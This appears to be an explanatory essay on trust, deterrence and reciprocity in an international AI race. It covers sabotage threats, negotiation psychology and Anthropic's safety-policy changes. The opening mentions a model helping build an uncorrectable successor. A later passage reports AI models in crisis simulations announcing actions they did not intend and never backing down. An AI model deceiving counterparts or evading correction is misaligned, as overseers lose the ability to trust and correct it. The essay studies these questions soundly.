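A model that respects the guarantee might also help to build a successor that does not. Developers could try to make every generation pass the guarantee on to the next, but nobody knows how to do this reliably. Success would also be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct a system with faulty goals, and a method for making an AI system's principles permanent would work for bad principles too.

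Patell and Guest do not expect any single measure to be enough. They hope that several together might be, but acknowledge that the more drastic ones depend on future technology and that the US government is very unlikely to accept them today.

### How doubt makes reassurance easier

The game assumes that the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage, but no government can know this. The physical and political obstacles are large. As Rendall and colleagues report, James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power, and other analysts think spies would soon erase any lead. A rival may also think that the United States will not be the one to gain the advantage, or would not use it.

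Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so. Multiplying the two gives a 25 percent chance of a dominant America. If the rival would again lose 2 from war and 10 from domination, it stays at peace as long as it sees more than a 20 percent chance that America is security-seeking. If it were certain that the United States would get the advantage, that chance would have to be above 80 percent. Modest signals might therefore be enough to prevent a war, although they could not prove that America was security-seeking.

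Sunk costs can also regain some value as signals when an exploitative party doubts that racing alone would bring a large prize. In the shared example, suppose it sees only a 10 percent chance that the prize will be 10, and otherwise expects 3. The prize is then worth 3.7 on average, so the party gains 1.7 from being trusted. A security-seeking party gains 2, so only it would accept a sacrifice between 1.7 and 2. This stops working once the chance of the large prize reaches one in seven. A penalty for breaking a promise would still have to exceed 7.5, because the exploitative party can wait to see whether it has the advantage before deciding.

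A government that wants to reassure its rivals with sacrifices should therefore make them early, while a decisive advantage still looks remote. But early signals have more time to become outdated as leaders change, which is why Patell and Guest value regular diplomacy even though they regard private assurances as cheap talk. Repeated contact gives a rival fresh evidence of Washington's current aims and gives Washington a chance to learn whether the rival believes it.

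Doubt about the advantage may not reassure the rival for long. If progress in AI convinced the rival that the advantage was real and close, the trust it required would rise from 20 percent towards 80 percent, and it might attack even though its opinion of American intentions had not changed. If the rival instead expected to catch up after a few years, the United States would need to make its restraint credible only for that period, which is much easier than guaranteeing it permanently.

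### The case for deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would not leave their survival to a rival's good intentions. They expected each power to threaten to sabotage any project that might give another power control of the world, and called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the sabotage could range from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on the computing and energy supplies that training needs.

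Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from an assurance that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They want states to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, begin with milder measures, and keep their projects visible to each other. They think the most important activity to deter is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors and one country might suddenly leap ahead.

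Patell and Guest's model supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view of unsupported assurances, but they object that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether a state could deliberately build trust by changing its own incentives. The two strategies also overlap more than this objection suggests. A country that leaves its data centres exposed to sabotage, as Hendrycks and Khoja advise, gives its rivals some control over its future behaviour. This is close to a foreclosure guarantee, and an exploitative government would be much less willing to accept it than to make a promise.

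Like other threats, a threat of sabotage needs some reassurance to work. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the same framework to a general audience, asks Washington to threaten rival projects with retaliation and says the framework would help maintain strategic advantage. A rival might conclude that America meant to stop everyone else's project while continuing its own, and would then have little reason to stop.

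Critics doubt that sabotage would remain limited. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warn that it could lead to military escalation, and that if developers protected their projects against every other kind of attack, states could threaten only missile attacks. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that a government may miss a rival's breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for one and attack without cause. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and that open communication about threats would reduce them. This is partly fair, but making sabotage more acceptable could also make mistaken sabotage more frequent.

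Both strategies depend on how much a rival would lose by attacking. With the earlier numbers, a rival certain that America would gain the advantage stayed at peace if its trust was above 80 percent. If it could stop the project through sabotage and lose only 0.5, instead of the 2 it would lose in a war, it would need trust of more than 95 percent to hold back. Even if it saw only a 25 percent chance of American dominance, it would need more than 80 percent. Reassurance alone might therefore prevent a war, but it is unlikely to prevent sabotage when the saboteur would lose so little. Hendrycks and his colleagues have the stronger argument here, provided that a saboteur does lose little and the victim does not strike back.

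### Whether to seek the lead at all

Katzke and Futerman think a country should avoid getting into a position where it has to prove its restraint. They argue that an American race to superintelligence could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations, each of which undermines the case for racing. If rivals had not noticed the technology's importance, America would have nobody to race. If America planned to hide its progress, it would have to conceal enormous data centres, energy use and the movements of researchers. If rivals held back from war because they expected to win the race, it would be so close that America could not count on winning or spare time for safety.

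Espionage adds another difficulty. If rivals can steal the leader's research, the leader pays for their progress and loses its advantage, but if they cannot, they have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman mention a war game about an AI race in which countries falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

Games of this kind reflect their designers' assumptions, and experts disagree about the risk of preventive war. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of estimates and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at the low end. An advocate of racing could also reply that America may gain the lead without seeking domination, because its companies are ahead. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without a project to build superintelligence. But rivals may not see the difference, so a country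 that follows Katzke and Futerman's advice might still need some of Patell and Guest's measures.

A joint limit would address the problem earlier. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to restrict large training runs and dangerous research, with verification to make up for their lack of trust. In the shared example, an agreement that kept both sides well short of a decisive advantage would hold the exploitative party's prize at 3, and a penalty just above 0.5 would make it comply. If that party could train in secret until the prize reached 10, the same penalty would not deter it, so the parties would have to detect a hidden project before it succeeded.

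## How negotiators misread demands and concessions

The calculations in the treaty example assume that a government estimates how often each type of party would send a given signal, then changes its trust by the right amount. Psychologists have documented many cases in which people appear not to do this. In a typical experiment, one group reads a proposal believing that its own side wrote it, another reads the same words believing that a rival did, and the two groups reach different conclusions. It makes sense to consider who is making a proposal, so this difference isn't necessarily a mistake. To show that people misread signals, an experiment has to rule out that someone who started with the same beliefs and reasoned correctly would have reacted the same way.

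### Proposals that lose value when a rival makes them

In the 1980s, the psychologists Constance Stillinger and Lee Ross and their colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. They told some that the plan came from President Reagan, others that it came from unnamed policy analysts, and others that it came from Gorbachev. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) reports that 90 percent thought the plan was even-handed or good for the United States when it was attributed to Reagan, compared with 80 percent for the analysts and 44 percent for Gorbachev. Ross called this reactive devaluation, meaning that people value a proposal less because an adversary has made it.

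*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same effect among people living through the conflict. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli peace plan lower when they thought the Palestinians had written it. Both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side. Jewish hawks even reacted this way to their own government. Like Arabs, they thought a proposal from Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not.

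People who react like this may have good reasons. Korobkin (2006), in *Psychological Impediments to Mediation Success*, draws on experiments and his own work as a mediator to offer four explanations. Recipients may fear that the other side knows something about the terms that they don't. They may dislike the other side enough to want to deny it anything it values. They may take the offer as a sign that better ones will follow. Or they may find available terms less attractive than unavailable ones.

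Only the last of these is clearly a misreading. The first could explain the whole gap between Reagan and Gorbachev. Suppose that 20 percent of the arms treaties that look fair contain a hidden disadvantage for the United States, and that Moscow would propose 90 percent of these flawed treaties and 30 percent of the sound ones. Out of 100 treaties, it would propose 18 flawed and 24 sound ones, so an American should be only 57 percent sure that a Soviet proposal is sound. If an American president would propose 10 percent of the flawed treaties and 60 percent of the sound ones, the same American should be 96 percent sure that the president's proposal is sound. The survey does not rule out this reasoning, because pedestrians who knew little about missiles had good reason to judge the plan partly by who proposed it. The Israeli results could have the same explanation.

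Korobkin thinks another of Ross's experiments comes closer to isolating the fourth explanation. Undergraduates imagined that they had done unpaid research for a professor who then relied on it in an article. The professor might reward them with $900 or with credit as a co-author. Students who were offered either reward rated the other as more valuable. Korobkin argues that the students could not have learned anything from the offer about what either reward was worth to them. That is probably a little too strong, because undergraduates may have only a vague idea of what authorship is worth, and a professor who would rather pay $900 than share it gives them a clue about its value.

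### What the other side's approval means

If people assume that whatever is good for a rival is bad for them, they should also value an agreement less when the rival supports it. Malhotra and Ginges (2010), in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, tested this in a telephone survey of 450 Israelis in spring 2006. They asked about the Geneva Accords, a two-state plan that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations negotiated in 2003. Each participant imagined one of nine combinations of Israeli and Palestinian poll results, then said whether they would vote for an agreement based on the accords. The table shows the share who said yes.

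| | Most Palestinians support it | No information on Palestinians | Most Palestinians oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Israelis support it | 59% | 58% | 54% |
| No information on Israelis | 49% | 55% | 49% |
| Most Israelis oppose it | 36% | 30% | 52% |

Palestinian support made no significant difference on average. Participants voted yes 48 percent of the time when most Palestinians supported the accords and 52 percent when most opposed them. They seemed to care more about whether the two populations felt the same way. When the polls matched, 55 percent voted yes, compared with 46 percent when they did not. Malhotra and Ginges argue that people want a balanced agreement because a side that feels cheated will not carry it out. Participants did rate the accords as easier to implement when the polls matched.

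That preference is rational, since an agreement that the other side will abandon is worth little. But the evidence for it is weak. The difference in votes narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and most of it comes from the bottom row, where each figure is based on about 50 people. The finding that Palestinian support did no harm is also weaker than it looks, because the imaginary polls barely changed what participants believed. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that most Palestinians supported the accords averaged 3.5 after a favourable poll and 3.0 after an unfavourable one.

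*The Effect of News Coverage Concerning the Opponents' Reaction to a Concession* reports that the other side's response did matter in a slightly different case. Israeli Jews' opinion of a compromise Israel had offered depended on whether the news report they read said the Palestinians had accepted or rejected it. The two results can both be right. When a rival accepts a concession, the side that made it may wonder whether a smaller one would have been enough, but public support in the rival country for a finished agreement is a reason to expect it to last. A president who wants support at home for an AI agreement may therefore do better to wait until the terms are settled before announcing that the other side is satisfied.

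### Character and circumstances

Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that when another state does something unwelcome, governments tend to attribute it to that state's character and plans, and overlook the part their own actions played. When the other state does something they like, they tend to credit their own influence. They see themselves as responding to circumstances, and they expect others to see this too. A government that reasons like this will treat its own excessive demands as precautions and its rival's as evidence of ambition.

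Correspondence bias is the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character when their circumstances would explain it just as well. Gilbert and Malone review the research, which began with a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris. Students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimated each writer's true attitude towards him. Even when they knew the writers had been assigned a side, they rated those who wrote favourable essays at about 44 on a scale from 10 to 70, and those who wrote hostile ones at about 23. That 21-point gap is a lot to infer from assigned essays, though a careful reader might infer a little, because people probably argue better for what they believe. The experiment did not measure how much better, so it cannot show exactly how much of the gap was an error.

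Jervis's evidence is historical, which makes it even harder to separate error from sound judgement. A government knows its own motives directly but has to guess at its rival's, so it would explain its own behaviour and its rival's differently even if it had no bias.

Korobkin describes how such explanations can reinforce each other in a lawsuit. Both sides begin with an honest mistake about the strength of their case. The defendant, too confident of winning, makes a low offer. The plaintiff takes it as a sign of disrespect and refuses to make a counteroffer. The defendant concludes that the plaintiff is not serious about settling and refuses to raise the offer. When a mediator finally persuades the plaintiff to name a figure, it is extremely high, which confirms the defendant's suspicion.

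In the treaty example, suppose the second government receives identical clauses on military sites from an ally it trusts at 95 percent and a rival it trusts at 85 percent. At the earlier rates of over-asking, 40 percent for security-seeking governments and 80 percent for exploitative ones, its trust falls to 90 percent for the ally and 74 percent for the rival. It is right to treat the two differently, but it would still sign with either because both figures are above the two-thirds threshold. Now suppose it assumes that an honest rival would hardly ever over-ask, and lowers the 40 percent rate to 10 percent for rivals only. Its trust in the rival then falls from 85 percent to 41 percent, and it races.

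The second assumption is probably backwards. An honest rival trusts the other government less than an honest ally does, so it has more reason to fear hidden training sites and should ask for extra insurance more often. A negotiator who sees an ally's demand as insurance and a rival's as a threat may have forgotten how their own country looks to the rival. Researchers could test this by showing officials the same draft AI treaty under different governments' names and asking how many honest governments would have written it. Officials who gave lower figures for rivals would have to explain why.

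### Why bad news weighs more than good

People tend to react more strongly to negative information than to comparable positive information. Psychologists have found this negativity bias in attention, memory, learning and decision-making, and people show it without intending to. The survey study *Quick on the Draw* applied the idea to relations between states and found that Americans responded more strongly to hostile signals than to reassuring ones. If officials do the same, a government that wants to repair trust after one hostile act may need several friendly ones.

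A perfectly rational observer can also react more strongly to bad news than to good news. Suppose 90 percent of security-seeking governments would invite foreign scientists to a safety conference, and 60 percent of exploitative ones would do so to look harmless. An observer who thinks a government is equally likely to be either type should raise the probability that it is security-seeking to 60 percent after an invitation and cut it to 20 percent if none arrives. The estimate changes three times as much after the bad news because a missing invitation is rarer and harder to reconcile with security-seeking intent.

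A survey that compares how people interpret a friendly act and a hostile one cannot demonstrate bias unless it also establishes how often friendly and hostile states each do both. Respondents who know that hostile states often behave well for a while have a sound reason to discount good behaviour. For a negotiator trying to reassure the other side, the cause of this discounting matters less than its size, but it does affect the remedy. A gesture that is harder to fake will help if observers discount friendly gestures because they are easy to fake, but it may not help if they discount all good news.

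### Who believes a costly signal

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, in *The Price of Peace*, argue that the cost of a signal depends partly on who is looking at it. They ran two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which was a costly signal to Americans because it limited Iran's nuclear programme. People tended to accept information that fit their general beliefs about the world and dismiss the rest. Those who needed the least reassurance were the most likely to change their minds, so the signal divided people more than it united them.

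Some division of this kind would appear even among people who reason correctly. Suppose that a security-seeking government is three times as likely as an exploitative one to accept strict inspections. If a government accepts them, someone who saw a 10 percent chance that it was security-seeking should raise that estimate to 25 percent, and someone who saw a 50 percent chance should raise it to 75 percent. Both give the evidence the same weight, but the gap between them grows from 40 points to 50. Sceptics may also have different beliefs about how often hostile states accept inspections, and a survey of opinions before and after an agreement cannot show whether those beliefs are reasonable.

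It is harder to excuse people whose opinions move in opposite directions after they see the same evidence. Korobkin summarises a well-known American experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing, and afterwards said it held its original view more strongly. A reader with firm beliefs can sensibly suspect a study that contradicts them, but should not become much more confident after reading two studies that reach opposite conclusions. However, the participants were reporting their own changes of opinion, and may have been declaring their loyalty as much as describing a change.

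Prior beliefs matter even more when conduct is ambiguous. In the 1950s, students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a film of a rough football game between their universities and counted the fouls. The Princeton students counted more than twice as many by Dartmouth as by their own team, while the Dartmouth students counted about the same number for each. Inspectors counting chips would have less room to disagree. But if an AI agreement forbade "dangerous research" without defining it, each government would have to judge for itself whether it and the others had complied.

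Discussion among advisers may not correct these errors. Kertzer and his colleagues ran a large experiment in which some people judged an adversary's resolve alone and others did so in groups. The groups started with significantly higher estimates than the individuals and changed them less in response to new information. Pooling its members' knowledge might give a group good reason to hold its first estimate more firmly, but that does not explain why the estimate was higher. The experiment concerns resolve, and groups might behave differently when judging whether an adversary would keep an agreement. If the pattern carries over, a group of advisers' impression of the first draft could matter more than the concessions that follow it.

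### What leaders and intelligence services notice

Officials have to notice a signal before they can interpret it. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives to compare how political leaders and intelligence services judged an adversary's intentions in three cases: Britain and Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration and the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration and Gorbachev. Leaders relied heavily on vivid evidence, especially their impressions from personal meetings, and interpreted it according to what they already expected, while intelligence services concentrated on the adversary's military capabilities. For instance, Reagan and Shultz gave weight to how Gorbachev behaved in private, while American intelligence focused on Soviet forces.

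This division may be sensible. Leaders meet their counterparts but are poorly placed to count missiles, and analysts are in the opposite position, so each group may rely on what it can judge best. Yarhi-Milo's cases do not prove that either group was irrational, because an archive cannot show what a president would have concluded with an analyst's information and beliefs. They do show that a signal can influence one audience but not another. If a Chinese leader spoke movingly about the danger of losing control of AI, an American president might be impressed while US intelligence services reported that China was still building data centres, and the president and the services could then each think the other had been fooled.

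Governments might also ask AI models to judge a rival's intentions. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed, and sometimes announced actions they did not plan to take. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. These results are very weak evidence about human negotiators, because the models had no country at risk and had learned from a lot of human writing about crises, including the theories that the simulation was meant to test. A different scenario or set of instructions might also have produced different behaviour. The simulations are more useful as a warning to governments that plan to rely on such models for advice,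 since a model that never gives way may not recognise when a rival is offering a way out.

### When a demand misleads the party that makes it

A party can misread a concession because of its own earlier demands. In a series of experiments, Korobkin gave law students the role of lawyers negotiating a settlement. He told them the minimum their client would accept, and gave half of them an ambitious target and half a modest one. All then considered an offer that met the client's minimum but fell short of the ambitious target. The students with the ambitious target were more likely to prolong the negotiation and to do things that risked ending it. The target gave no information about how much they needed or what they would get in court.

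A rational negotiator might hold out if a high target suggested that the other side could pay more. The experiments do not entirely rule out this explanation, but Korobkin interprets them as showing that people treat their target as a reference point and see anything below it as a loss. Many other experiments have found that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain.

Over-asking to leave room to bargain can therefore change what a government wants, as well as alarm the other side. Suppose the first government in the treaty example needs only a chip count, but its leaders have spent a year telling each other and the public that they will get into every military site. When the second government offers the chip count, they may see it as a defeat, although it meets their original need. If they refuse, the second government will conclude that they always wanted more. They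 would want more by then, but the first government did not when it wrote the draft.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Neutral mediators are the best-known remedy for reactive devaluation. Korobkin and Chris Guthrie asked people to play injured plaintiffs considering a settlement proposed by either the defendant or a mediator. When the defendant had treated the plaintiff badly during the lawsuit, people were more likely to accept the terms if they came from the mediator. When the defendant had been polite and respectful, it made no difference who proposed them. This suggests that mediation helps overcome spite. Korobkin and Guthrie found no evidence that it also reduces suspicion that the other side is acting on hidden information.

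In talks on AI, the larger problem is likely to be each government's fear of what the other's experts have built into the text. A mediator can say that the terms look fair, but may not know about the other side's secret programme either. To help, a neutral technical body would have to answer specific questions, such as whether counting chips would reveal a training run spread over many small sites. Its answers would be evidence that a government could give weight to without liking or trusting its rival any more.

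Polite conduct may achieve part of what mediation does with much less effort. Korobkin reviews one study in which disputants were much more likely to accept an arbitrator's award if they thought the process had been fair, even when the award was the same. In another, a shop assistant's manners had more effect than the generosity of the refund on whether dissatisfied customers would return. Governments are not customers, and a ministry would be wrong to sign a bad treaty because its counterparts were courteous. But courtesy takes little effort, and an honest government gains nothing from rudeness that gives its rival another reason to refuse.

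Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States to test the effects of asking people to take the other side's perspective, a seemingly natural remedy for attribution errors. They found that scholars had overstated its benefits and that it could backfire when people felt that the other country threatened their identity or goals. Imagining a rival's point of view may help someone discover a fear that explains its behaviour, but it may also lead them to imagine a more detailed plot.

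Mediators can also ask both sides to evaluate several possible terms before either has proposed any. A government that has already called a clause acceptable will find it awkward to reject it later because its rival proposed it. Korobkin recommends this approach but warns that a plaintiff who would accept $50,000 may tell the mediator the minimum is $75,000, hoping to get more, and then come to regard $50,000 as a loss. In the same way, a government that privately needed five inspections a year but told the mediator it needed ten could end up rejecting an agreement it would originally have accepted. If the mediator kept written answers secret and revealed only where they overlapped, retreating would be less embarrassing, but each side would still have a reason to exaggerate.

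## Matching concessions and matching pledges

Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. A single misreading can do lasting damage when each side bases its next move on the other's last one, but negotiators still have good reasons to reciprocate. Haynes and Yoder (2024), in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*, describe the conventional wisdom that reciprocity both encourages cooperation now and helps states with compatible aims learn to trust each other. Their own model shows that a party may have to choose between these benefits.

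### Tit-for-tat and the price of a mistake

The simplest reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe it as the first formal model of reciprocal altruism. It became famous around 1980, when it won a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between programs submitted by game theorists. In each round, a player earned 5 points for defecting while the other cooperated, 3 if both cooperated, 1 if both defected and 0 for cooperating while the other defected.

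Now suppose each move has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, perhaps because a company breaks a training limit without its government's knowledge. If two governments playing tit-for-tat have been cooperating and the first defects by mistake, the second defects in the next round, while the first cooperates because the second had cooperated. They then swap roles every round until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting every time.

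Call the long-run share of cooperative moves *p*. A player cooperates if its rival cooperated last time and it makes no mistake, or if its rival defected and it does make one:

*p* = 0.99 × *p* + 0.01 × (1 − *p*).

This simplifies to 0.02*p* = 0.01, so *p* is one half. The average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25, because the players spend a quarter of the rounds cooperating, a quarter defecting and half alternating. Rarer mistakes delay the decline, but *p* still settles at one half for any error rate above zero.

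Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 that a more forgiving version does much better. With Axelrod's payoffs, their player forgives one defection in three. After a defection it cooperates if it means to forgive and makes no mistake, or if it means to retaliate and slips, which has a probability of

1/3 × 0.99 + 2/3 × 0.01 = 0.337.

The long-run share then satisfies

*p* = 0.99 × *p* + 0.337 × (1 − *p*),

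so *p* = 0.337 / 0.347, or about 97 percent.

A player that forgave more often than one time in three would invite exploitation. Someone who defects once against a cooperative partner earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the partner retaliates while the defector goes back to cooperating, the defector earns 0 instead of 3. If the partner retaliates two times in three, the expected loss is 2, which cancels the gain.

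The more a party can gain by cheating, the less its rival can forgive without encouraging it. In the shared example, an exploitative party gets 2.5 from mutual restraint and 3 from racing alone, and its rival could forgive up to half of its defections before constant cheating became worthwhile. If racing alone were worth 5, a single defection would gain the party 2.5 and guaranteed retaliation in the next round would lose it 2.5, so any forgiveness would make defecting worthwhile. At 10, even guaranteed retaliation would not deter cheating. Tit-for-tat also requires a next round in which the victim can still hurt the cheat, which a decisive strategic advantage might prevent.

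In simulations reported in *The Evolution of a Unified Framework of Reciprocity*, individuals favoured responding to how a partner had treated them (direct reciprocity) when they met often or when information from others was especially noisy. Responding to how a partner had treated others could sustain cooperation among individuals who met only occasionally. Two governments that rarely deal with each other over AI may therefore have to pay more attention to how the other keeps its agreements with third countries.

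### Osgood's announced concessions

Forgiveness repairs cooperation, but one side has to cooperate first. Two players who copy each other and begin by defecting will keep defecting until one of them makes a mistake. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side deliberately start cooperating by making a series of small concessions. His programme is known as GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction).

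Osgood wanted a government to explain publicly that it was trying to reduce tension, then announce each step before taking it. It would invite the other side to respond however it chose, and carry out the step on schedule whether or not the other side had promised anything. The steps had to be easy to verify and small enough that the government could still defend itself. If the other side reciprocated, the next steps would be larger. If it took advantage, the government would resist that move and then resume the series.

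If a government announces a concession in advance, its rival is less likely to miss it or to mistake it for an accident or a retreat under pressure. Repeated concessions also give a suspicious rival more than one chance to notice them.

The usual historical example is the nuclear test ban. On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Ten days later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and on 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the episode "the Kennedy experiment" and saw it as a test of ideas like Osgood's.

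Kennedy's 1963 speech announcing a halt to atmospheric nuclear tests may have made a test ban easier to reach, but nobody can say how much. He used the same speech to announce that test ban talks would soon begin in Moscow, so both governments had already decided to negotiate. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them only months before. The United States also gave up little by halting, since it had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could continue testing underground. In an earlier period of matched restraint, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

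Laboratory studies give Osgood's ideas more support. In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues had students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a partner whose moves the experimenters controlled. Students generally cooperated more when the partner announced it would cooperate and then did. But the experimenters guaranteed that the partner would keep its word, and the students risked very little. The experiments also didn't show whether the students would have kept cooperating when cheating paid.

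### How strict reciprocity hides intent

A party that rewards every cooperative act and punishes every hostile one gives a hostile rival a strong reason to cooperate. Haynes and Yoder point out that the rival's cooperation is then weak evidence of what it wants. If the party responds less strictly, fewer hostile rivals will cooperate, so cooperation becomes better evidence of benign aims. But the party loses the cooperation of hostile rivals that would have cooperated under a stricter response. Haynes and Yoder illustrate this tradeoff with British foreign policy before the First World War.

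In a simplified example with invented numbers, a government deals with 100 others, of which 60 are security-seeking and 40 exploitative. Each of the 100 decides whether to join a system of incident alerts, and the government then decides whether to restrain itself in the next round. Its restraint raises an exploitative government's payoff by 1, as before. Joining lowers exploitative governments' payoffs by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1. The security-seeking governments all join because they want the alerts anyway.

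If the government always restrains itself after cooperation and never after a refusal, all 40 exploitative governments cooperate. If it restrains itself 75 percent of the time after cooperation and 25 percent of the time after a refusal, cooperating raises the chance of restraint by only 50 percentage points, so only 20 of them think it worthwhile.

| Extra chance of restraint earned by cooperating | Governments that cooperate now | Trust in those that cooperate |
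|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 100 | 60% |
| 67 points | 87 | 69% |
| 50 points | 80 | 75% |
| 10 points | 64 | 94% |

With strict reciprocity, the government gets alerts from everyone, but its trust in each of them is still only 60 percent. That is below the two-thirds threshold, so it could not safely agree to a training limit with any of them. The 67-point row corresponds to forgiving one refusal in three. In this example, forgiveness limits the damage from mistakes and makes cooperation slightly more informative.

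The tradeoff arises only if the government is unsure whom it faces and the exploitative party wants the government's restraint enough to pretend. Security-seeking parties must also be willing to cooperate for a smaller reward. The government's restraint is worth 2 to them, so if joining raised the chance of it by only 10 percentage points, they would give up no more than 0.2 to join. If joining required them to give up more than that and they had no other reason to join, they would refuse too, and the government would get neither cooperation nor information.

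A less responsive policy is also hard to maintain, because once cooperation has raised trust to 75 percent, the government will want to restrain itself every time. Exploitative governments that foresee this will join after all, and trust will fall back towards 60 percent.

A party that wants both cooperation now and knowledge of its rival can partly avoid this problem by relying on different conduct for each. It can strictly match the rival's record on incident alerts, because a true warning is useful whatever the sender's motives. To judge whether the rival would keep a limit on training, the party can look at conduct it has not offered to reward, such as the rival's domestic laws or whether the rival continues to send alerts after the party has failed to send one.

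### Anthropic's changed terms for pausing

Developers also make commitments that depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards the company's models would need at each level of capability. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

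Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy was conditional too. The company started from strong safeguards, and a footnote allowed it to relax them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Some commitments remain unconditional, including its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons.

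A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating, but Anthropic no longer commits to adopting the most demanding safeguards before its competitors do. Under its new policy, it promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the costs are comparable. This could help good practice spread, but another company would have to go first, and if every developer waited for the others, none would adopt the most demanding safeguards.

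Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might not be able to achieve some of the planned safeguards alone. According to Firstpost, it also told Business Insider that competition had intensified. Williams and Freund mention another problem with the old policy: the prospect of an expensive pause gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold.

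The new policy burdens Anthropic much less than a pause would, though it exposes the company to criticism. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and explain any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress on them. By April it had met two, launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention, according to its record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It has since published further Risk Reports. An April revision lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers.

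Another revision made clear that Anthropic is free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Any developer has that freedom, so the statement is no evidence of whether Anthropic would use it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments. Williams and Freund also disliked losing the pause, but they had doubted that Anthropic would ever carry it out. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

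The new terms could have come from a security-seeking company that would pause if its competitors did but feared pausing alone, or from one that never intended to pause. The revision is better evidence of how little the old promise constrained Anthropic than of the company's intentions. Some people lost trust in the company when it changed the policy, but that penalty was too small to prevent the change.

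### Outside evaluators and the promise to match

Anthropic's next major pledge did not depend on its competitors. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and called on governments to require it of other developers.

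The pledge resembles one of Osgood's steps. Anthropic announced it in advance, invited others to respond and began carrying it out about a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

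Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to those. Reuters reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic seems to have accepted less control in METR's case. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish.

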